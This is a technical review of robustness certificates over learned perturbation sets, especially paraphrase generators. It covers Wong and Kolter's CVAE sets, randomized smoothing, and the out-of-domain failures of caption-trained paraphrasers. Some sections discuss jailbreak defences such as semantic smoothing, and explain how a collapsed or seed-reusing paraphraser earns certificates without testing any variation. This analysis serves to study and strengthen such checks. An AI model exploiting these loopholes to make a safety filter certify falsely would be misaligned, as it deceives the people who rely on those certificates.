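# Paraphrase generators on unfamiliar text, and robustness guarantees that depend on the input

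## Perturbation sets, paraphrase generators and robustness certificates

A robustness certificate is a guarantee that a machine-learning model gives the same answer to an input and to every permitted variation of that input. Work on such guarantees started with images, where the permitted variations are usually small changes to pixel values. For text, the natural counterpart is the paraphrase. A chatbot that has to disclose that it is a machine should do so however the user words the question, and a filter that blocks a dangerous request should also block rewordings of it. Nobody can write out all the paraphrases of a sentence, so some researchers use a paraphrase generator, a model that produces rewordings of a text meant to keep its meaning. The certificate then covers whatever the generator returns, so its usefulness depends on how well the generator paraphrases the particular text.

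### Adversarial examples and norm balls

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, in a way that should not change the right answer. Examples include graffiti that makes a classifier misread a traffic sign and pixel noise too faint for a person to notice. Any claim that a model resists such inputs needs a threat model, which states what the adversary can do, including which changes to the input are allowed. The perturbation set of an input x, written S(x), contains the versions of x that the allowed changes can produce. The model's answer should stay the same for all of them.

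Once the set is fixed, an attack is a search. Take a classifier h, the correct label y, and a loss ℓ that is large when h is wrong. The attacker tries to

maximise ℓ(h(x'), y) over all x' in S(x).

A certificate at x is a proof, or a statistical bound at a stated confidence, that no x' in the set changes the answer.

The most common perturbation set is the norm ball, which contains every input within a distance ε of the original:

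S(x) = {x' : ||x' − x|| ≤ ε}.

The double bars denote a distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, for example, the ball contains every image in which no pixel value differs from its value in x by more than ε. The rule is the same for every x, and anyone can check whether x' belongs to the set by subtracting one image from the other.

### Why no formula lists the paraphrases of a sentence

Text is discrete. As *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out, imperceptible noise is impossible in text, and most changes to a sentence make it ungrammatical. One solution is to allow only changes that a rule can describe. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), the adversary may replace each word with one from a fixed list of neighbours if this does not make the text much less probable under a language model. This set of changes is explicit, but it is far smaller than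 the set of paraphrases because it excludes every rewording that changes the order or number of words. It can also include changes that are not paraphrases, since replacing "good" with "best" sometimes changes what a sentence implies.

Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, measured how far hand-made lists of translations fall short of being complete. To score machine translations against all correct translations of a sentence, they built a tool with which annotators recorded alternatives for each phrase and combined them into a network of alternatives for the whole sentence. The annotators worked on 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words. With all the annotators' work pooled, the median sentence had more than 20 billion English versions, but the networks still lacked some translations that people had produced independently. Turning such a translation into the nearest version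 in the network took edits averaging 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half the edits were trivial, such as an optional "the" or a variant spelling. The other half were substitutions that are acceptable in one context and wrong in another, a distinction that a formula cannot capture.

### Learning the set from pairs

Images have the same difficulty once the changes of interest go beyond pixel noise. No equation describes all the ways a street scene can look in different light. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, proposed to learn the set from examples instead. Their method needs pairs (x, x̃), in which x̃ is a changed version of x, and it trains a generator g that takes x together with a latent code z, a vector of numbers that determines which variation comes out. The learned perturbation set is everything the generator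 can produce from codes of limited size:

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ||z|| ≤ ε}.

The norm ball is now defined in the space of codes instead of the space of images, and g maps it to a set of images.

Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which has three parts. An encoder receives both members of a pair and outputs a normal distribution over codes, written q, that describes the change from x to x̃. A prior network receives only x and outputs a second normal distribution p, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The decoder is g itself: given x and a code, it tries to rebuild x̃. Training maximises

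E_q [log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(q(z | x̃, x) || p(z | x)).

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds x̃ accurately from the encoder's codes. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior's. The penalty matters because a new input has no partner, so only the prior is available for judging which codes are plausible. Wong and Kolter therefore centre and scale the ball with the prior: z = u·σ(x) + μ(x), with ||u|| ≤ ε. Because μ and σ are outputs of a network, the set changes with the input without following a fixed rule. They choose the smallest radius for which the ball contains the encoder's mean code for every pair in a validation set.

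A certificate over this set is the claim that

h(g(z, x)) = y for every z with ||z|| ≤ ε.

The certificate is a property of the classifier and generator combined, at one input. It does not cover real variations that g cannot produce. If g ignored its code and always returned x, the certificate would still be formally correct, but it would establish only that h(x) = y.

### Two measures of quality, and a theorem with a condition

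Unlike a norm ball, which is defined by a formula, a learned set might not contain the changes it is supposed to represent. Wong and Kolter therefore define two properties for judging a learned set, both of which refer to a known pair (x, x̃).

The *necessary subset* property holds with approximation error at most δ if the set S(x) contains some x' close to the real variation x̃, meaning that d(x', x̃) < δ for a distance d such as mean squared error. An adversarial threat model needs this property because an attacker can exploit any variation that the set lacks.

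The *sufficient likelihood* property is for the case where codes are drawn at random from a distribution p_ε over the ball. Each code z gives the decoder an output distribution p_θ, with θ = g(z, x), and the property holds at level δ if

E_{z ~ p_ε} [p_θ(x̃)] ≥ δ.

So the generator has to produce the real variation with reasonable probability, not just have it somewhere in the set. This matters more for producing extra training data than for resisting an adversary.

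Their Theorem 1 links the first property to training. It assumes that the CVAE has reached given thresholds: the reconstruction term is at least R, and the KL term is at most ½ΣKᵢ, where Kᵢ bounds the contribution of the i-th dimension of the code. Then there is a code within radius ε of the prior's centre, on the prior's scale, for which ||g(z, x) − x̃||² ≤ δ, with

ε = Br + √(ΣKᵢ) and δ = −(2R + m log 2π)/(1 − α).

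Here m is the number of values in the image, r is the radius of a ball that contains a fraction 1 − α of a standard normal distribution over codes, and B is a constant that depends on the Kᵢ.

The proof starts from the decoder's output distribution, which is normal and centred on g(z, x), so the log-likelihood of x̃ is, up to a constant, minus half the squared distance between g(z, x) and x̃. A lower bound on the average log-likelihood therefore gives an upper bound on the average squared error under the encoder's distribution. If the average error is low, some code near the centre must also have a low error. With α = 0.1, for example, an average error of 0.9 implies that the ball contains a code with an error of at most 1. The KL bound then shows that a code close to the encoder's centre is not far from the prior's. A second theorem similarly bounds the average error over the whole ball,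 but with a constant that grows exponentially in the Kᵢ.

The theorem depends entirely on the thresholds. Where the generator rebuilds x̃ badly, R is low and δ rises in proportion to the error; where the encoder and the prior disagree, ε grows. The formula remains true in both cases, but it no longer implies that S(x) contains anything close to the real variation. Training lowers the average loss over the training pairs, but the loss can still be high for some inputs, and this is more likely for inputs unlike the training data. No one can check the condition for a new input, because both terms require x̃, which is missing. Later papers keep the proviso. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the result as one that holds "under favorable optimization conditions", and *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues,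 2022), which builds on the result, warns that the assumptions "may not hold in practice".

Neither property limits what else the set contains, as Wong and Kolter discuss in an appendix. They give the example of a function that is zero everywhere except for a spike of height a and width 2/a². As a grows, the function's average goes to zero while its maximum goes to infinity. A generator's error can likewise be tiny on average and enormous at some code inside the ball. For images they do not regard this as a serious fault, since a set that includes rotations will always have members far from any one x̃. The problem is harder to dismiss for paraphrases, because a set could contain every true rewording of a sentence, and so have perfect coverage, while also containing sentences that mean something else. The theorem does not bound the share of outputs that keep the meaning, here called faithfulness.

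### What the reported errors measure

Wong and Kolter report a mean approximation error of 0.005 for image corruptions and 0.006 for changes in lighting. For corruptions, they used CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, with 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption at the highest severity. They trained the generator on corrupted versions of the training images and measured the error on corrupted test images. For lighting, they used about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and measured the error on 30 held-out scenes. Both tests used images the generator had not been trained on, but the results are averages, and in each case the test images came from the same source as the training images.

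The paper's results labelled "OOD", for out-of-distribution, give accuracy on three corruptions absent from training: Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. A classifier trained adversarially on the learned set reached 89.9% on these, against 68.1% for ordinary training. The results measure the classifier's accuracy on new corruptions of familiar CIFAR10 images, and the generator plays no part at test time. Neither the paper nor its appendices include a test of the generator on images from another domain. The approximation error for an out-of-domain input, meaning one unlike those on which the generator was trained or tested, is therefore unknown even in the setting where the method has the most support.

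### From images to text

A text version of the generator predates the image work. In *A Deep Generative Framework for Paraphrase Generation*, Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues (2017) trained a variational autoencoder on pairs of sentences, with both the encoder and the decoder conditioned on the original. The pairs came from captions that different people had written for the same picture, cut to 15 words, and from questions marked as duplicates on Quora. Drawing several codes z and decoding each gives several paraphrases of a sentence, so the definition S(x) = {g(z, x) : ||z|| ≤ ε} applies to text unchanged.

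Theorem 1 only partly applies to text. Its distance bound relies on a decoder that outputs a normal distribution around a point, but a text decoder assigns probabilities to words, and the squared difference between two sentences has no meaning. The averaging step still works because the negative log-probability of a sentence is never below zero. If the reconstruction term is at least R, some code in the ball gives the known paraphrase a log-probability of at least R/(1 − α). This is a weaker kind of containment, since the decoder can give the paraphrase some probability and still return a different sentence, and it depends on the same thresholds as before.

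Other work stays in a continuous space and never produces a sentence. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) trains language models against a "continuous paraphrase", its term for a perturbation of the model's internal activations that is made as large as possible under a constraint meant to preserve the query's meaning. This suits training because gradients can find the worst case. The perturbation is harder to interpret as a threat model, because an adversary who can only type has no direct way to produce it.

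The more common approach today is to ask a language model for rewordings. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) draws N transformed copies of a prompt, runs the protected model on each, and takes a majority vote over judgements of the responses. A distribution, written x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴺ⁾ ~ T(x), replaces the perturbation set. A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every string some probability, however small, so the set of everything it could produce would include texts of any meaning. A usable certificate therefore has to refer either to a finite list of outputs or to the probabilities with which outputs appear.

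### Proofs over a set and bounds from samples

A deterministic certificate is a proof that covers every member of the set. Wu and colleagues obtain one for learned image sets by joining the generator and classifier into a single network that takes the code z as input, then verifying that network over the whole ball. Their verifier builds a looser version of the network by replacing each curved activation function with straight-line bounds that enclose it. Any answer proved for the looser network also holds for the real one. When the looser network yields a counterexample, the verifier checks it against the real network and tightens the bounds if it is not genuine. Out of 100 correctly classified CIFAR10 images, they certified 84 against fog at a latent radius of 0.1 and 11 at 0.5. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the count for shearing fell from 76 at radius 0.1 to 4 at 0.2. The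 proofs are exact about the joined network, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the guarantee depends on the generator, and they propose that people inspect its output.

For text, a proof is simplest when the set of perturbations is finite. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses an explicitly declared family of meaning-preserving edits, so verification requires only arithmetic on the numerical representations of the texts. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, prompt the language model Vicuna to rephrase a sentence five times, convert the results into vectors with a sentence encoder, draw a box around those vectors, and prove that a small classifier gives one answer throughout the box. The box has infinitely many points, so the proof can extend to rewordings that Vicuna never wrote. But most of those points correspond to no sentence,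 and some may correspond to sentences with a different meaning, a problem they call the embedding gap. The encoder cannot be inverted, so no one can list the sentences inside the box.

Statistical certificates replace the proof with sampling, and the term covers two different guarantees. One is randomized smoothing, which Wong and Kolter apply to codes. The method adds normally distributed noise of standard deviation s to the code, classifies the resulting images, and returns the most frequent label. If that label has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, it remains the most likely label when the centre of the noise shifts by up to s·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Only p is estimated by sampling, and Wong and Kolter use 10,000 draws and accept a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. At the largest noise level, they certified 39.4% of CIFAR10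 test images at radius 3.9 and none at 10.2, while the full learned set extends to 28. *SAFER* (2020) applies a similar idea to text, with random synonym substitutions in place of noise.

In smoothing over pixels, a defender who receives an image altered by an attacker can add noise to it, and the certificate covers the resulting vote. In smoothing over codes, however, the certified vote uses codes applied to the original x. A defender who has only the altered input x̃ would have to run the generator g on x̃, and the construction doesn't ensure that g treats x and x̃ alike.

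The other statistical guarantee is a bound on how often the model fails. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure for language models. The tester declares a distribution of prompts, draws N of them independently, counts the acceptable responses, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true rate with a stated confidence such as 95%. Suppose that 1,000 independent rewordings all leave the answer unchanged. The failure rate is then below 0.3% with 95% confidence, since at any higher rate 1,000 rewordings without a failure would occur less than one time in 20. The lower end of the interval is zero, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as trivial, because it cannot distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails rarely. An attacker needs only one rewording that changes the answer, and if the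 rewordings were drawn evenly from a billion, a failure rate just under 0.3% would mean that almost three million of them do.

A model's size largely determines which kind of certificate is available. In the survey by Casadio and colleagues, deterministic proofs for text cover networks of roughly ten thousand to a million parameters, while randomized smoothing has reached models of about a billion. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that proof methods also lose precision on modern language models and need access to parameters that companies do not release. They accept that isolated failures are inevitable in such a large input space, so they certify a probability over prompts instead of the absence of any failure.

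## How the permitted changes vary from one input to the next

In general, a perturbation set is a function that takes an input and returns a set of inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) writes it as U: X → 2^X, where U(x) contains everything an adversary may submit in place of x. Every perturbation set varies with the input in this sense, since the norm balls around two different photographs contain different images. Perturbation sets also differ in how we find out what U(x) contains, and this is the difference that matters for trust. A rule written in advance determines the contents of a norm ball, while the contents of a learned set depend on how a trained network processes x.

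### Rules that need no trained model

A threat model is fixed if one rule decides, for every pair (x, x'), whether x' is an allowed change of x, and nobody needs a trained model to apply it. The norm ball is the standard case for images, and edit distance is its closest equivalent for text. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify text classifiers over the set

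S(x) = {x' : d_Lev(x, x') ≤ k}.

They compute a number G that bounds how far one edit can move the classifier's margin, the gap between its scores for the predicted class and a rival class. Dividing the margin over the closest rival at x by G and rounding down gives the number of edits the prediction is sure to survive. On AG-News, a news dataset, they verified 38.80% of predictions at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. *CERT-ED* (2024) gives a statistical certificate over the same kind of edit-distance ball, valid with probability 1 − α. The percentages are modest, but distance 2 means two character edits for any input, whether it is a sports report, a chemistry abstract or a string of random symbols.

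A fixed rule can still permit the wrong changes. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one character, so a Levenshtein ball of radius 1 treats them as equivalent. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) gives an image example in which the ball around a picture of a bird contains pictures of deer. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, relies on radii small enough that the true label should stay the same for every in-distribution input. So even a fixed rule depends on a judgement about familiar inputs. But if that judgement is wrong for some other input, the rule still defines the set exactly, and a critic can expose the mistake with a single pair of sentences.

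Using a single radius for every input is also a compromise. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) describes two points of different classes so close together that large balls around them overlap. No classifier can be both accurate and robust at both points, because points in the overlap would need two labels. Shrinking the radius everywhere removes the overlap but gives up robustness at a third point that is far from any other class. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* gives each training image its own radius to address this. There are good reasons, then, to allow more change at some inputs than at others, but doing so requires a way to choose the amount for each input.

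### When a model sets the limits

In an input-dependent threat model, a model's behaviour at x determines the allowed changes. Let S_g(x) be the set that a generator g produces at x under declared settings, such as a radius or a number of samples. Retraining g from a different random start, with x and the settings unchanged, could therefore add or remove members of S_g(x), but it would not change the norm ball or the Levenshtein ball.

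Membership is also harder to check. Testing whether x' belongs to a learned set requires searching for a code that produces it, by minimising d(g(z, x), x') over the allowed codes. Wong and Kolter use 50 steps of projected gradient descent, which moves the code in the direction that lowers the error and returns it to the ball of allowed codes whenever a step leaves it. If the search finds a code that reproduces x' closely, then x' is at least approximately in the set. If it finds none, x' may still be in the set, because the search may have missed a better code.

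Some threat models combine explicit lists with the output of a language model. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* starts from a fixed list of neighbours for each word, then uses a language model's probabilities to rule out some substitutions. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* requires an explicit, finite list of rewordings for each text, so anyone can check whether a given rewording is included. In its experiments, the language model GPT-5 wrote the lists, so their quality depends on how GPT-5 handled each text. The certificate explicitly assumes that the paraphraser is faithful, but the proof does not establish this. Semantic smoothing can add another dependence on the input, since a learned policy may choose which kind of rewording to apply to each prompt.

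Despite its similar name, input-dependent smoothing keeps the allowed changes in a fixed ball and varies only the amount of noise, σ(x), with the input. Its certificates can be mathematically false because the usual radius formula assumes the same noise throughout the ball. A neighbour x₁ receives its own noise level σ(x₁) and can end up with a different label. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs a case in which the procedure reports an invalid radius far above 50. Wong and Kolter's smoothing avoids this error because x stays the same while the code changes. Their certificates are valid for S(x), though it is uncertain what S(x) contains.

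### Where the input enters Wong and Kolter's model

Wong and Kolter start from a ball that is the same for every input, {u : ||u|| ≤ ε}. The input then enters through

z = u·σ(x) + μ(x), followed by g(z, x).

The prior network computes the centre μ(x) and the width σ(x) of the region of codes from the input x, and the decoder's output for each code also depends on x. A certificate that states only ε therefore omits how both networks affect the permitted changes at x.

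If the code has one dimension and ε = 3, z can move 0.6 either way from its centre at an input where σ(x) = 0.2, and 6 at an input where σ(x) = 2. Both values are within the range Wong and Kolter allow for the corruption model, since they restrict the variance to between 0.001 and 10, which puts σ(x) between about 0.03 and 3.2. If the output of the decoder g changes at the same rate per unit of code at both inputs, the same ε allows ten times as much change at the second. If g were ten times as steep at the first input, the difference would cancel, so the amount of change depends on both σ(x) and g.

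On familiar inputs, σ(x) should come to match the spread of real variations, because the KL penalty in training pulls the prior towards the codes that the encoder assigns to them. On an input unlike the training data, training has not fitted σ(x) to real variations. Suppose that at both inputs in the example a real variation corresponds to a code 1.5 away from the centre, and that codes more than 4 away produce something that is no longer a variation of x. Where σ(x) = 0.2, the real variation is at u = 7.5, outside the ball of radius ε = 3. Where σ(x) = 2, it is at u = 0.75, inside the ball, but the ball also contains codes between 4 and 6 away from the centre, which do not produce variations of x.

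The definition also doesn't guarantee that x belongs to its own set. Setting u = 0 gives g(μ(x), x), which may differ from x. Wong and Kolter trained one corruption model to produce only corrupted images from clean ones, and another on random pairs that included clean images as targets. The second needed a radius of 34 instead of 28, and they suggest this is probably because it had to produce the originals too. A certificate for a norm ball always covers the original input, but anyone using a learned set has to check the classifier's answer on x separately.

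The meaning of each radius depends on the data. For image corruptions, Wong and Kolter report results at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the encoded corruptions' distances from the prior's centre, measured on the prior's scale. The type of corruption also varies with distance. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but excludes frost, fog and snow. In the lighting model the 50th percentile is 7.35, so radii are not comparable between the two models. Wong and Kolter describe certification at 7.35 as robustness to 50% of lighting perturbations. This is a fair summary for scenes like those they measured, but for other scenes, the share of real lighting changes within the set defined by that radius is unknown.

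Two generators with similar radii can also produce sets of very different sizes. To check their method, Wong and Kolter trained two networks to imitate a norm ball on images of handwritten digits, where the correct set is known. The fully connected network had a radius of 28 and the convolutional one a radius of 29. Their approximation errors (the distance from a known variation to the nearest member found) were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.27. But the distance to the farthest member found was 0.65 for the fully connected network and 0.35 for the convolutional one. Wong and Kolter take this as a sign that the convolutional network was probably restricting the size of its set.

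### Omitted paraphrases, changed meanings and collapse

Let P(x) be the set of real paraphrases of x. A deterministic certificate for a classifier h covers S(x), but the person relying on it usually wants to know about P(x). S(x) and P(x) can differ in three ways.

The set may omit real paraphrases, which is a failure of coverage. A medical chatbot, for example, should advise against aspirin for small children. Given "Can I give my two-year-old aspirin?", a paraphraser might return "May I give my two-year-old aspirin?" and other polite variants, but never "kid's 2 and burning up, aspirin ok?". If the chatbot fails only on that last wording, the certificate over S(x) is still true, even though the chatbot does not handle every paraphrase of the question. Omission never causes a deterministic certificate to fail, because removing members from a set cannot create a counterexample. *Proof-Carrying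 Certificates for LLM Pipelines* states the same point for its own measure, in a lemma that the largest distance between a text and its listed rewordings never shrinks as the list grows. A paraphraser with poor coverage therefore makes a classifier look more robust. With statistical bounds, the classifier can look better or worse, since the omitted paraphrases may be harder or easier than the rest.

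The set may also include sentences that mean something else, which is a failure of faithfulness. If a paraphraser turns "take the tablet before meals" into "take the tablet after meals", a good classifier of dosing instructions should change its answer. The proof over S(x) then fails, and the system issues no certificate even though the classifier answered correctly. If h gives the same answer for both sentences and the proof succeeds, the certificate holds for every real paraphrase in the set, but h is wrong not to change its answer. If every output differs in meaning from the input, a certificate over S(x) is true but guarantees nothing about P(x).

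Unfaithful outputs weaken a statistical bound by a calculable amount. Suppose the answer changes on at most a fraction q of the generator's outputs, and a fraction f of the outputs is faithful. Faithful outputs that change the answer make up at most q of the total, so the failure rate among faithful outputs is at most q/f. If q = 0.3%, this limit is 0.5% when f = 60% and 30% when f = 1%. The certificate reports only q, so its reader can't distinguish between these two cases.

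When the generator collapses, it returns nearly the same output whatever the code or random draw. If the output is a copy of x, the certificate is true but covers only x. If it is a stock sentence such as "Please provide the text you would like me to rephrase", the certificate applies to that sentence, not to x. Casadio and colleagues' method, which proves a result over a box drawn around five rewordings, has the same weakness. If all five are identical, the box shrinks to a single point, and smaller boxes are easier to verify.

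### How collapse earns a certificate

Consider a defence that draws N rewordings of a prompt, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. To certify the winning label, it needs evidence that the label has a probability above one half over the generator's outputs. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, work out how many votes that takes. After a unanimous vote, the lower end of the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval at significance level α is the value of p for which N agreements in a row would occur with probability α/2:

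p^N = α/2, so p = (α/2)^(1/N).

At the usual 5% level, α/2 is 0.025. Seven unanimous votes give a bound of 0.025^(1/7) = 0.59, which is above one half. Six give 0.54, but five give 0.48, which is too low. A single dissenting vote among seven lowers the bound to about 0.42, so a system with seven votes can certify only if all seven agree.

Now suppose the paraphraser returns the same stock sentence seven times. A deterministic classifier gives that sentence the same label each time, so the vote is unanimous and the bound is again 0.59. The method issues the certificate without having tested any variation of the prompt.

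A certificate is harder to obtain with a working paraphraser. If the classifier keeps its answer on 90% of a prompt's rewordings, seven independent draws all agree with probability 0.9^7, or about 48%. The system therefore withholds the certificate more than half the time, even though the majority label has a probability of 0.9. With a collapsed paraphraser, the system issues the certificate every time the one sentence receives the right label. Drawing more samples makes the contrast worse, because 1,000 copies of the stock sentence raise the lower bound to 0.996.

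The statistics in this example are sound, but the distribution is a problem because it contains only one sentence. The Clopper–Pearson interval requires independent draws with the same probability of success, and a generator that always returns the same sentence meets both conditions. The true probability of success over its outputs is 1, so a lower bound of 0.59 is correct.

Seven identical outputs can also result from a software fault, such as reusing one random seed for all seven draws. The draws are then not independent, and the bound itself can be false. Suppose the classifier keeps its answer on half of the possible rewordings. Repeating one draw seven times then produces a unanimous vote for that answer half the time, and the system reports a probability of at least 0.59 when the true value is 0.5. This error should occur in at most 2.5% of cases, but it occurs in 50%. The seven votes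 look the same whether the generator has collapsed or the seed was repeated.

Smoothing over latent codes gives larger certified radii in the same way when the generator collapses, meaning that it ignores its code and returns x. For image corruptions, Wong and Kolter chose the largest of their three noise levels, 3.19, so that they could certify a radius of 10.2 if the classifier gave all 10,000 draws the same label. None of the test images reached that radius. With a collapsed generator, every image that the classifier labels correctly would reach it, because all 10,000 draws would be the same picture.

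*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* guards against a related failure in the encoder, the network that turns each text into a vector. An encoder that maps every text to the same vector is perfectly stable under paraphrase, but useless. The paper therefore measures two squared distances from the original text: R²_inv, to the farthest of the listed paraphrases, and R²_sig, to the nearest of a list of meaning-changing edits. A text passes if

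Δ² = R²_sig − R²_inv > 0.

The constant encoder scores zero on both distances and fails. But a collapsed paraphraser, whose listed paraphrases are all copies of the original, still passes. R²_inv is then zero, and Δ² is positive as long as the encoder's output changes at all under the meaning-changing edits.

### What a single certified accuracy averages over

Papers on certified robustness usually summarise their results as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the classifier is correct throughout the perturbation set:

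certified accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(x') = yᵢ for all x' in S(xᵢ)].

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds for the i-th input and 0 otherwise. Under a fixed rule, the same kind of change is permitted for every input in the sum. When a generator supplies the sets, a success may mean that the classifier correctly classified a wide range of real paraphrases, or only a single copy of the input. A failure may mean that the classifier is fragile or that a paraphrase changed the input's meaning.

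Suppose a test contains 100 questions and the classifier answers all the originals correctly. The paraphraser works well on 60 questions and returns copies for the other 40. If the classifier would also answer correctly on real paraphrases of half the questions in each group, the system certifies 30 of the first group and all 40 of the second, for a certified accuracy of 70%. A better paraphraser that works on all 100 questions would reduce this to 50% with the same classifier, so comparing the two systems by certified accuracy would favor the one with the worse paraphraser.

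The experiments in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* show how much a result can depend on the texts and the list of changes. GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits for each of 209 short questions, and a panel of three other language models checked them. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large as the encoder, about 30% of the questions had a positive Δ². In a second experiment, all 64 longer paragraphs did. Pooling the two groups would give about 46% and hide the difference between them.

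Results for the short questions also varied with the kind of change. When the paraphrases differed from the original only in spacing, capitals or punctuation, and the meaning-changing edits replaced one named entity with another, 97% of the questions passed. With the same encoder and questions, but with free paraphrases and edits to a single attribute, such as a date, 45% passed. The paper calls this breakdown exploratory because it was not in the registered plan, but the direction fits the lemma about larger lists, in that narrowing the permitted rewording makes the test easier.

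Averages can mislead even when the threat model is fixed. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a classifier that always predicts the same class can achieve an arbitrarily large mean certified radius over a test set, given enough samples per input. In their example with two equally common classes and 50 samples, this constant classifier scores 0.565, while one that is right on 90% of noisy copies of every input scores 0.544. The constant classifier's whole score comes from the half of the inputs that belong to its class. Certified accuracy at a set radius is less extreme, because each input counts at most once, but it can still be high when the method fails on a group of inputs.

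Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of p_A, the probability of the most likely label at each input, instead of a single average. When a paraphraser generates the set, this would show which inputs have paraphrases that get different labels. It would not show where the paraphraser has collapsed to returning one sentence, because p_A is then 1, the best possible value. To distinguish those inputs from the ones where the classifier is robust, a report would also have to include the faithfulness and coverage of the paraphrases at each input.

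## Paraphrase models trained on sentence pairs, outside their training domain

Before general language models could reword text, researchers trained paraphrasers, such as the variational autoencoder of Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues, on pairs of sentences that were supposed to mean the same thing. Most tests of these models on unfamiliar text date from 2018 to 2020. The tests are outdated as a measure of quality, but they are still the clearest record of how a paraphraser loses faithfulness, coverage or both on text unlike its training data.

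### What counts as a domain

In this literature, a domain is usually a dataset. *Paraphrase Generation* (Zhou and Bhat, 2021) lists the main ones. MSCOCO has about 490,000 image captions, and two captions of the same picture count as paraphrases. Quora has about 149,000 pairs of duplicate questions, and WikiAnswers has 18 million pairs of similar questions. A Twitter dataset pairs tweets that link to the same page. ParaNMT has 51 million pairs from sources such as novels and laws, made by translating the Czech half of a Czech–English collection back into English. The average sentence length is 10 to 15 words in all five. A model trained on captions therefore learns from short descriptions of visible scenes and hardly any questions, instructions or arguments.

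Models also learn a loose notion of paraphrase from the sentence pairs. Captions are paired because they describe the same photograph, but two people describing it mention different things. Mao and Lee (2019), in *Polly Want a Cracker*, cite human ratings of how well the paired sentences match, which were 3.38 out of 5 for captions and 4.82 for Quora questions. Even Quora's duplicates can differ in meaning. Niu, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models*, give an example in which a 27-year-old's question about whether it is too late for medical school is paired with a question about how old is too old to start. A model that learned such pairs perfectly would still add and drop details, so some unfaithfulness comes from the training data rather than from a change of domain.

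### Why a decoder falls back on frequent phrases

A trained paraphraser writes one word at a time. For an input x, it gives an output y with words y₁, …, y_T the probability

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · P(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x).

Each factor depends on the input and on the words already written. Suppose x is so unlike the training data that the encoder's representation of it gives the decoder no useful information. The decoder can then do no better than predict the next word from how often it follows the preceding words in the training paraphrases, P(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}). If "man" comes next in 20% of the training captions that contain "photograph of a", and no other word does in more than 10%, a decoder that picks the most probable word will write "man", even though that would be wrong for 80% of those captions. It chooses each later word the same way and so produces a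 fluent sentence that resembles the training captions more than the input.

### The man in a suit and tie

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *A task in a suit and a tie*, documented this failure. They trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on 331,163 caption pairs from MSCOCO. A second version, Transformer-PB, also received a semantic parser's labels for who does what to whom in each sentence. For comparison, they rebuilt the variational autoencoder of Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues.

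Human raters judged the outputs in three ways. In the first task, five people saw a caption and a model's paraphrase and decided whether the two meant approximately the same thing. Many real caption pairs would fail that test, so in the second task the raters also saw a reference pair from the dataset and were told to assume its captions matched. The third task used 1,000 images from CHIA, a different collection of captioned pictures. Three raters saw each image with its caption and decided whether the model's paraphrase was also an acceptable caption.

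| Share of outputs that raters accepted | MSCOCO, sentence pair only | MSCOCO, reference pair shown | CHIA, image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 19.0% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Transformer | 31.1% | 45.6% | 18.0% |
| Transformer-PB | 36.4% | 66.5% | 28.0% |
| CHIA's own captions | – | – | 78.2% |

Transformer-PB's fall from 66.5% to 28.0% is not due to domain alone, because the raters answered a different question for each figure. It is safer to compare the 28.0% with the 78.2% that CHIA's own captions reached in the same column, where the question was the same. The 78.2% is not a human ceiling, because software produced those captions from the text that accompanied the images online, for instance by replacing a singer's name with "pop artist". Still, the column shows that a model trained on captions produced acceptable paraphrases for little more than a quarter of another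 set of captions.

The outputs on Wikipedia sentences were so poor that Wang and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate them. The plain Transformer turned a description of a statue lit by four footlights into a sentence about baseball players on a field. It turned a sentence about a woman going to bed and one about democracy and conscience into descriptions of a man in a suit and tie, with a hat in the first and a cell phone in the second. Transformer-PB stayed slightly closer to the topic. Given a sentence about a man who lost his notes and his books on Indian birds in a fire, it reused the words "fire", "birds" and "books" in a caption about a yellow fire hydrant near a box of birds and some books.

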